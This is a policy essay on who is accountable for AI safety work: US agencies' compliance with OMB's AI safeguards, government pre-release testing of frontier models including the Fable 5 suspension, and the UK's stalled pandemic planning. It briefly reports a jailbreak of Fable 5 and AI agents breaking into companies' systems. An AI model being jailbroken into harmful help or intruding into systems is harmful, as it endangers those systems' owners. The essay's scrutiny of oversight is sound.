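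If the agency skips a safeguard without a waiver, it must stop using the AI, but it doesn't face a fine. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person who lost a payment would probably need another law to challenge the decision. Outsiders may also learn of the problem late, because OMB requires agencies to report on pre-deployment testing only once a high-impact system is fully deployed.

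### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had already postponed most of this work once. In December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 1,757 uses of AI, including 227 that could affect rights or safety. Burgan, in *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*, reports that 206 of the 227 had extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often asked to postpone tasks such as independent evaluations and impact assessments. M-25-21 then gave all agencies until April 2026.

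In the 2025 inventory, 41 agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI, of which 445 were high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, including tools to summarise clinical data and a voice bot for its call centre, according to Government Executive (2026).

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when reporters contacted 28 agencies around the deadline.

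| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported every safeguard in place for its one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
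| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use; reclassified another use as not high-impact |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had not published an updated inventory or replied |

Homeland Security and Justice matter most among the agencies that hadn't published an update. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data, shows that together they had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. One is Mobile Fortify, a Homeland Security app that agents use to photograph people and confirm their identity. Homeland Security was operating under a partial government shutdown, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse because agencies already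 knew about the deadline.

Outsiders can't tell how many high-impact systems had all seven safeguards on April 3, because agencies updated their inventories at different times or not at all. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies may have done the work without reporting it there, but the public can't check.

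The answers agencies did give are not very reassuring either. AI Analytics counted 127 high-impact uses for which agencies provided information on pre-deployment testing. The testing was complete for 45 and still in progress for 82. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 uses and considered appeals inapplicable to another 34. These figures may predate some agencies' April updates, so the situation at the deadline was probably somewhat better.

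Waivers seem to be rare. FedScoop describes one for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons in old documents. The Department of Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review, although the department didn't consider the tool high-impact. OMB is best placed to count waivers because it receives a report of each one.

Agencies needed 206 extensions in 2024 but apparently very few waivers in 2026. Some had caught up, but an agency can also avoid a safeguard by reclassifying a system, calling it a pilot or leaving a field blank. The blank fields are the most worrying, because it is unclear whether anyone decided to go ahead without the safeguard. TSB's unrecorded decision to test only one data centre was a similar case.

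### When AI is "a principal basis" for a decision

Agencies also reported deciding that 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four high-impact uses. Many agencies argued that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision.

Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories where it could match the entries. Of the uses that agencies had previously classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 were now classed as high-impact and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which help FBI field offices prioritize threats. Another eight uses were newly classed as high-impact.

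Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the analysis for Brookings, calls the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it might also cover a tool that only sorts documents, and staff who have to assess hundreds of such tools may assess none of them carefully. The Trump administration has the same concern about paperwork. In a White House statement (2025), an official in charge of federal technology blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

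The definition of "high-impact" is difficult to apply, for example in hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that a tool that summarises job applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reads the underlying records before deciding. If officials just accept the AI's output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

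This distinction is sensible, but it means the same software can change category when staff get busy and stop reading the files. Seeing the AI's summary first may also influence an official's judgment, as with the nurse who hears a colleague's answer before checking the dose. The chief AI officer receives a written explanation of why a tool isn't high-impact, but it may describe how managers expect staff to work rather than how they do. The officer could learn more by checking how often officials open the original application and how often they disagree with the AI.

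### Should the same person promote AI and police it?

M-25-21 lists promoting AI first among the chief AI officer's duties, and its introduction tells agencies to appoint someone to "champion their agency's AI goals". The same officer oversees compliance and decides on waivers, and has a reason to be lenient if superiors judge them by how much AI the agency adopts. The White House wants faster adoption, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that officers who know this will tend to favor it too. The EU code would assign promotion and oversight to different executives.

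The conflict is greater if the officer has a second job. M-25-21 lets agencies appoint an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. A chief information officer with both jobs could waive tests of a system that their own department built or bought. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when the officer changes or the post becomes vacant, so OMB should know how often this happens. But the public inventories have no field for the officer's name, other posts or length of service.

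There are good reasons for the same officer to promote AI use and decide on safety waivers. An officer who helps teams adopt AI will probably hear about a new system while there is still time to test it, whereas a separate safety office might hear only shortly before launch. One senior person who sees every waiver can also spot patterns. Agencies may struggle to find two qualified people. Brookings found that just under 3% of more than 56,000 federal technical job advertisements since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees reported an average of five uses of AI each, so a second officer there would often have little to do.

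Larger agencies must have an AI governance board, which is a partial check on the chief AI officer. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and its members include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and legal advice. The chief AI officer is the vice-chair and can grant a waiver without the board's approval, though M-25-21 requires the officer to coordinate with "other relevant officials" first.

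The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is more independent. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance. In March 2026 GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten challenges that agencies face and recommended that OMB update the guidance or help agencies share more information. OMB did not comment on the draft report. GAO can report weaknesses to Congress, but it can't order an agency to switch off a system.

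One officer per agency seems reasonable for most systems. When AI could lead to someone losing their benefits, liberty or medical care, a second official who doesn't report to the chief AI officer should also have to approve any waiver. This would take little time as long as waivers remain rare. It wouldn't help with doubtful classifications or blank fields, which seem to be the larger problem. For those, the governance board could review a sample of decisions to classify systems as not high-impact, and OMB could require agencies to report their test results before deployment.

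## Government testing of AI models before release

A federal agency that tests AI for its own use can refuse to deploy it. Governments have much less control over the models that developers release to the public. The US and the UK test some of these models before release, but only if the developer agrees. The EU can demand access to a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one.

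### Three testing bodies

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
| Legal basis | None of its own; part of the Commerce Department | None of its own; part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The AI Act; part of the European Commission |
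| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |
| Leader | An acting director, who also runs the parent institute | A director in the department | A director in the Commission |
| Reports to | Commerce Department, and informally the White House | The technology secretary, who answers to Parliament | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament |
| Can delay a release | No | No | No routine approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
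| Must publish its tests | No | No | No general duty |

The UK government set up its institute in 2023 without passing a law, so a minister could also redirect or close it without one. The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk, and this notice often comes before release. The Office can then evaluate the model if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. But the Act doesn't require it to test every such model.

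Even when government testers publish their results, they may do so only after the model is released. The UK and US institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software development and how well its safeguards worked. Anthropic could use the results before it released the model, but its customers could not, because the institutes published their joint report four weeks after the release, in November 2024.

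### The US centre and its agreements

The US centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Biden. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office but kept the institute, which his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed CAISI. Its main role stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when the administration replaced "artificial" with "super" in its official vocabulary.

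In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major US developer now takes part, but Meta is not among the five companies it names. The article also says that the centre has no permanent legal standing and that bills to give it one had not passed.

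The centre has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November, the head of the parent institute was also the centre's acting director, according to an Associated Press report carried by La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

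The same report gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, and critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but an informal reporting line makes it harder to find out who changed a test or withheld a result.

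### A second route, led by an intelligence agency

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another way for the government to examine models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model" before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models are covered.

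The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Sources differ on who is in charge of the benchmark. Alston & Bird says the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA share the job, while the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead and does not include the Treasury in that task. The testing centre's parent institute is only consulted, although the centre, CAISI, had described itself a month earlier as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

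The review is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence or any other compulsory approval. The legal publisher Mondaq reports that an earlier plan would have given the government 90 days. It thinks participation may become close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from national security officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also says that companies could come to feel they must comply.

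Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised the framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions classified, since a developer could train a model to answer them, but there seems to be less reason to withhold how long a review takes or who approves it.

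### How the government stopped Claude Fable 5

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more restricted relative of Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had worked on safety with the US government and others before the release. It is unclear which officials were involved or what they tested.

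On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the US. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company understood the reason to be a single jailbreak in which a user could ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of this, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new models from every developer.

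Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter didn't mention Fable 5. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the department had relaxed the controls. According to a later article in Fortune (2026), Lutnick confirmed this on X and wrote that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He did not explain in the post what had changed in the model.

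Anthropic therefore decided to release the models, and the Commerce Department decided when they could return. The testing centre is part of that department and may have advised on the order, but nobody has established publicly whether it did. Officials may have had the models before June and missed the jailbreak, in which case their testing was too shallow. They may have found it but reported it too late, after the release. Or they may have thought it unimportant until someone more senior disagreed. Without a published test report, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

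The order came during a wider dispute in which Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations but should protect such decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". The government may well have had a real security concern, but it didn't explain the order and was already fighting Anthropic in court, so the order was bound to look like retaliation. A published test would have been the best defence against that suspicion.

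### Who answers for a late, shallow or missing test?

Suppose a developer wants to give its model to trusted partners on August 15 and release it on September 1. It would have to give the government the model by July 16 to allow the full 30 days. If the agencies haven't finished by August 15, the developer can go ahead. It would be accountable for that choice, but it is hard to identify who in government would be accountable for the delay. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the resources and roles for developing the benchmark unclear.

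Outsiders cannot easily tell when a test is shallow. For example, testers may have examined a model in July, before an engineer changed its filter in August. Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows what it can do, but not whether the finished filters work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and so miss serious mistakes along the way. CAISI's acting director would be the obvious person to question about such gaps, but also has to run the whole institute.

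The government may never test a model, either because the developer declines or because the NSA's director decides the model isn't covered. Members of Congress with access to classified information could question the director about that decision, but the public couldn't because it doesn't know which models are covered.

Giving a public body more power also makes it easier to hold to account. The UK's technology secretary would have to answer to Parliament for a missed test, but could reply that the institute had no right to access the model. The EU's AI Office would struggle to make that excuse, because it has been able to demand access since August. If it left a dangerous model untested, it would have to explain whether it misjudged the risk or lacked the staff.

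### Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

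The Super Intelligence Force's first task is to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role in overseeing it within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the group's charter, which says the Force will also review how companies report breaches and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". Neither task involves testing models, and the announcement gave the Force no power to stop a release. The announcement also did not specify a budget or staff size, and the four leaders Trump named all have other demanding jobs.

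In October, Clayton said he wanted the government to be the "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said developers are responsible if their products hack someone, and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Such reports would help victims learn of an attack sooner but would do little to ensure that anyone tests a model before release.

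Like the chief AI officers in federal agencies, the Super Intelligence Force has to both promote AI and protect people from it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Clayton defending this dual role on the grounds that America promoted aviation and safety at the same time. Aviation is an awkward example, because Congress largely removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate in 1996, after the fatal ValuJet crash.

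Other steps since October have also left testing before release voluntary. On November 5, the Justice Department announced an AI task force to coordinate investigations and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Congress has considered bills to require tests before release, but apparently none has become law.

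### One office or several?

The main argument for a single national office is that it would be responsible for knowing whether all the tests had been done. At present, CAISI might assume the NSA is testing a model's hacking ability, while the NSA assumes CAISI's existing agreement covers it. A single office with a named head could keep one list of models and tests. It would also give developers a point of contact and Congress an official to question.

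The argument for using several agencies is that no single office can match their knowledge. The NSA understands cyberattacks better than a small standards body could, and biologists elsewhere in government can better judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen. Agencies with different methods are also less likely to share a blind spot. And if one office ran every test, the White House could influence them all by replacing one person. Burns's four-day tenure suggests this concern is realistic.

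The choice of agencies also affects what they look for. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the AP that leaders from intelligence and defence tend to treat AI safety as a matter for secrecy, and so neglect consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's role in the Force may partly address this, since his commission deals with consumer protection. But every extra agency that holds details of an unreleased model is another possible target for thieves.

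These arguments are compatible if one office is accountable for the testing and several agencies are responsible for doing it. The TRAINS Taskforce already brings experts together under the centre, but the centre lacks a permanent head and the authority to require another agency to finish its part on time. Congress could provide both, and could give the director a fixed term to make it harder for a president to remove one over an unwelcome result. Clayton's Force is senior enough to settle disputes between agencies, but it would be poorly suited to running the tests because its leaders have too little time and it is too close to the president.

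### Does testing without a veto only share the blame?

A government that tests a model but can't stop its release may share the blame if the model later causes harm, even though the developer made the decision to release it. The developer can point out that officials examined the model first, and the public may take the test for an approval. The officials may also play down a danger they had failed to spot.

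Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that testing is useful even if the government can't veto a release. A developer can fix the faults that officials find, and the government can warn hospitals or power companies before criminals get a similar model. The decision to release also stays clearly with the developer, which can't claim that a regulator approved the product. A veto would weaken that accountability, and an office with $10 million a year might approve models without enough time to review them properly.

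I find this reply convincing only if the results eventually become public. A developer that releases a model against the testers' advice has little to fear if nobody else knows what the advice was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". The US centre's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public reports, and the objection has become much stronger since the centre stopped publishing.

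The June order also shows that the US government can stop a model. Because it had no process designed for this, it used export controls after the release and gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A law creating that process could let the head of the testing office delay a release for a short, fixed period, with written reasons and a quick appeal. In the meantime, the testing agreements could require developers to answer serious findings in writing before release, and the centre could publish the findings and the answers once the faults are fixed.

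## UK pandemic planning: foreseen work assigned to one lead department

The UK government put its health department in charge of preparing for a pandemic long before Covid-19. It ran exercises to find gaps in its plans, and officials recorded what needed fixing. Yet in June 2020, about three months after the first lockdown began, the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from the largest recent exercise. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains how this happened.

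### One department for each risk

Local services handle most emergencies in the UK. When one is too big or complex for them, a "lead government department" manages planning and response. The transport department leads on rail accidents, for example, and the environment department on floods. The health department led on pandemics.

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinated this work through its Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The Secretariat ran the national risk assessment and advised other departments, but was not in charge of their preparations.

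From 2005 until just before Covid-19, official assessments ranked pandemic flu as the most significant civil emergency the UK faced. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people.

At 3% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 9% over three years and 46% over twenty. A minister who expects to stay for three years can therefore postpone the work and will probably leave before a pandemic starts, even though the country faces a large risk over the longer period.

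### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from central government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days they rehearsed the seventh week of a flu pandemic that had affected up to half the population. They concluded that the UK's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Many of the 22 detailed lessons were about practical problems, such as hospitals and care services being unable to take on enough extra patients.

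| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A committee of ministers discusses pandemic flu, without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion, and never meets again |
| March 2017 | The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board starts work at the committee's request |
| August 2017 | Katharine Hammond, director of the Secretariat, warns of "a lack of resource committed to the programme" |
| Early 2018 | The deadline for finishing everything passes |
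| April 2018 | Two ministers report that the board has achieved a lot but has more to do, and promise an update in early 2019 |
| November 2018 | The board meets, then not again for a year |
| July 2019 | The government formally removes the ministers' committee from its structure |
| January 23, 2020 | The board meets for the first time since November 2019 |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are incomplete |

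By January 2020 the board had finished a draft pandemic bill and some of the work on managing a large number of deaths. It had not finished planning for extra patients or reviewing the national pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011. The Welsh government apparently thought it should wait for the new strategy before acting, so the late review also delayed work in Wales.

It is hard to say who was accountable for the unfinished work on the lessons. The board had two co-chairs, one from the Cabinet Office and one from the health department, and included 14 departments and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It reported through two ministers to the committee that had stopped meeting. The health department also had an older flu programme whose work overlapped with the board's. Although the risk had one lead department, the programme to reduce it had two leaders, and each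 could easily assume that the other was pressing for progress.

In February 2016 a smaller exercise, Exercise Alice, tested how England would cope with a large outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a paper on South Korea's recent outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to allocate these actions but never did. Officials partly completed some of them, but not the South Korea paper or the quarantine planning. In September 2020 the department recognised that knowing more about how Asian countries had responded might have helped it build testing systems earlier.

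Although the health department was responsible for the risk of a pandemic, nobody was assigned the 12 tasks that would have reduced it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by putting someone in charge of biological-weapons risk and assuming that this person had also assigned every test.

### Was Brexit to blame?

Several witnesses told the Inquiry that pandemic work had stopped because of Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. This is partly true. In January 2019 the Secretariat put no-deal preparations first and paused everything except a few essential activities. Hammond called Yellowhammer a "really major consumer of resources".

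But the board had already missed its deadline by then. Hammond told the board in November 2018 that no-deal planning had increased significantly over the previous few months, though she had already warned about resources in August 2017. Hallett concluded that the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer.

Scotland's own flu board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly because of Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit. Scotland had still completed work on 14 of the 22 lessons when the pandemic struck, while the UK as a whole had completed work on eight by June 2020. This suggests that Brexit planning can't explain the whole delay. It doesn't show that Scotland's system was better, because its tasks may have been easier or its officials may have been quicker to call something finished.

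Such interruptions were also normal. The Cabinet Office had moved resources between competing demands for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. A department that can do its long-term safety work only when nothing urgent is happening will probably finish it late.

Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, learned more about supply chains, and built up stocks of critical medicines. These were real benefits, but they did not give hospitals or care homes a plan for extra patients.

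### Why the Inquiry wanted to abolish the model

Hallett recommended abolishing lead departments for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect all of society and need a response from many departments. She would keep them for rail accidents and floods. Her report gives four reasons:

- A pandemic can also cause a social and economic crisis, which no single department can own.
- Coordinating every other department is too big a job for one that also has to run its ordinary services.
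- Preparing involves trade-offs that the lead department can't settle. The health department might want new facilities at the border, but it would need the Home Office to build them, and the Treasury might object to the cost.
- The work crosses the UK's internal borders, so it needs someone at the centre who can coordinate with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

She wanted the Cabinet Office to lead instead. It would monitor other departments' preparations, help them correct problems and report unresolved ones to a single committee of ministers, led by the prime minister or deputy prime minister. The government would also hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish an action plan within six months of each exercise. A published plan would make it much harder to leave actions unallocated, as they were after Exercise Alice.

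### Wrong design or weak owner?

Border planning is the best evidence that assigning this work to one lead department was the wrong design. Jenny Harries, then head of the UK Health Security Agency, said the public health agency of the time could not solve the problem of port and border controls alone, because it needed support from "almost everybody" in government. More money for the health department would not have given it authority over the Home Office. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports, but this was incomplete when Covid-19 arrived.

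However, many of the unfinished tasks, such as writing a paper on South Korea and allocating the actions from Exercise Alice, did not need another department's permission. A lack of staff and scrutiny better explains why these tasks went unfinished than the choice of lead department does. The health department had also put its study of quarantine in East Asia on hold as part of a "workload prioritisation exercise".

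The Cabinet Office's record is a problem for the Inquiry's proposal, because its Secretariat co-chaired the board and paused its own pandemic work in 2019. As sole owner, it would still have had to choose between preparing for a pandemic that might never come and meeting a Brexit deadline a few weeks away. Sole responsibility might have made the work harder to set aside, but only if someone senior had asked about it.

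Hardly anyone asked, because the ministers' committee had stopped meeting and few outsiders knew enough to complain. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to help carry out the plans, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation took legal action. It did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022.

Hancock told the Inquiry he felt reassured that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure". Knowing that the work had an owner may therefore have made him less likely to check it, much as TSB's board relied on its chief information officer. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry's second report criticises "misleading assurances" from the health department in early 2020. Hallett adds that jargon and euphemism helped to hide unfinished tasks.

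Some of the most important tasks were missing from the list, a problem that neither explanation covers. Cygnus simulated a flu pandemic from its seventh week, so it didn't test how to stop a new virus from spreading at the start. In February 2017 the ministers asked officials to consider more radical ways to control transmission, but the board left this out of its work plan. Emma Reed, who co-chaired the board from February 2018, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. An owner who acted on all 22 lessons would have left the country better prepared, but still without a system for mass testing.

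The lack of resources and scrutiny probably explains more of the unfinished work than the lead department model does. The model matters most where one department needs another to spend money or change its plans. The same difficulty would arise if AI agents attacked hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time, because the UK AI Security Institute might warn of the attack but couldn't make hospitals prepare for it.

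### What the government changed

In January 2025 the government rejected the proposal to abolish lead departments. It agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more, but "in addition to" the lead department, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In April, Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister responsible for resilience, promised that a wider review would also deal with independent scrutiny (McFadden, 2025, *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett*).

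The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) describes the new arrangement, in which the Cabinet Office and the relevant department jointly lead on each whole-system risk. They have written an internal plan for every catastrophic risk, including when the Cabinet Office should take over the response. A new committee of ministers has overseen the work since July 2024. The government also promised to publish, by the end of 2025, what it expects of lead departments at each stage, from identifying a risk to recovering from an emergency.

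The government's main argument for keeping lead departments is that they know their sectors. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the company that operates the grid, while other departments dealt with the effects on hospitals and schools. Moving all this knowledge to the Cabinet Office would be slow and duplicate work. This is a good reason to let departments do the planning, but the Cabinet Office could still be accountable for whether they finish it.

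Joint leadership also looks similar to the arrangement that failed after Cygnus, when the same two departments co-chaired the board. The new version has some advantages, because the boards for some catastrophic risks meet more often and now have a committee to which they can take problems. But the government marked the recommendation for a simpler structure as "closed" even though the new committee's chair, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, is less senior than the Inquiry had wanted.

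In a later reply to the Inquiry's second report, the UK government wrote that the plans for emergencies such as pandemics define roles, structures and decision-making during the emergency. Those roles matter, but the work that stalled after Cygnus was due before any emergency. One of the two joint leaders should have to tell the ministers' committee, by a fixed date, which preparations are late.

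### Named officials who move on

For its largest projects, the government names a person as well as a department. This person, the senior responsible owner (SRO), receives an appointment letter, which the Cabinet Office and other departments publish. SROs should also expect questions from select committees, the groups of MPs that examine each department's work.

Under the Home Office's *Emergency Services Mobile Communications Programme ESMCP SRO appointment letter for Simon Parr*, Parr works full time on a new communications system for the emergency services. He is accountable to Parliament for the project, but he must submit key decisions to the department's most senior official and, where appropriate, to ministers, so other people may make the biggest decisions.

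Many senior responsible owners (SROs) leave before they can see the results of their projects. In 2016 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, looked at 73 projects that had been in the government's major projects portfolio since it began. Civil Service World's *NAO highlights continued turnover of major project leaders across government* reports that only four had kept the same SRO throughout, and that one had changed its SRO five times since September 2012. Turnover remained high even after the government made SROs more accountable by telling them to expect questions from MPs.

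More recent figures cover only defence. *Defence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Pollard, 2025), gives the average time in post for senior responsible owners (SROs) as 0.5 years in 2015–16 and 2.1 years in 2024–25. In the eight years between, the average ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 years. The minister cautioned that it is affected by projects joining and leaving the portfolio. If the figures include people still in the job, they also understate how long SROs eventually stay. But even if a typical SRO stays for four years, a military project of roughly average length, 20 years, will have five.

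The politician Kevan Jones blames short tenures and inexperience for poor purchasing and wasted money, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD project leads often without project management experience*. That is plausible, but turnover could also be partly a result of failure, since troubled projects may lose their leaders faster. In pandemic planning, Hallett counts the loss of institutional memory, often caused by rapid staff turnover, among the main causes of inaction. The two ministers who signed the April 2018 update had both left their posts by the end of July 2019.

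SROs also rate many of their own projects. NISTA (2026), the authority that oversees major projects, publishes a rating of how likely each one is to succeed. The rating comes from the SRO unless the authority has supported or reviewed the project within the past six months. At the end of March 2026, 34 of the 189 projects were rated red, meaning they had serious problems needing urgent attention. The next day the authority cut the portfolio to about 80 projects to concentrate on the most important, and left departments to manage the others. This may well help the 80, but it leaves many other SROs with less scrutiny from outside their departments.

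A senior responsible owner is better suited to a project with a budget and an end date, such as building a testing laboratory, than to general pandemic readiness, which is never finished. In both cases, the next owner needs to know what the last one left undone. A department could require anyone leaving such a post to list each unfinished task, its original deadline and the reason for the delay. The successor and the responsible minister would then sign the list. OpenAI, which has had three heads of Preparedness in three years, could do the same.

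## How accountability in companies differs from accountability in governments

If a company's safety programme had stalled as the UK's pandemic planning did, the company could have replaced both co-chairs in a day. It could also have dropped the unfinished tasks from its list without telling anyone, which would be harder for a government.

The standard comparison is the political scientist Richard Mulgan's *Comparing Accountability in the Public and Private Sectors* (2000), which concluded that companies are more accountable for their "bottom line", while governments face stricter demands over their policies and procedures. In *The accountability of Community Sector Agencies* (2001), he set out who is accountable in each sector, for what and to whom. The table starts from his framework and adds questions that matter for safety work.

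| Question | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| To whom does the owner of a task answer? | A manager, then the chief executive, the board and the shareholders | A senior official, then a minister or agency head, the legislature and the voters |
| For what goal? | Mainly profit, though some AI developers add a public mission | The public interest, which people define differently |
| What can the public see? | What the law requires and what the company chooses to publish | Hearings, audits and documents released on request, except for secret work |
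| What can happen to the owner? | Dismissal or lower pay, and occasionally a lawsuit or prosecution | Public criticism, a transfer or a resignation; dismissal is usually slower |
| How long do they stay? | As long as they and the company want | Often until the next posting, reshuffle or election |
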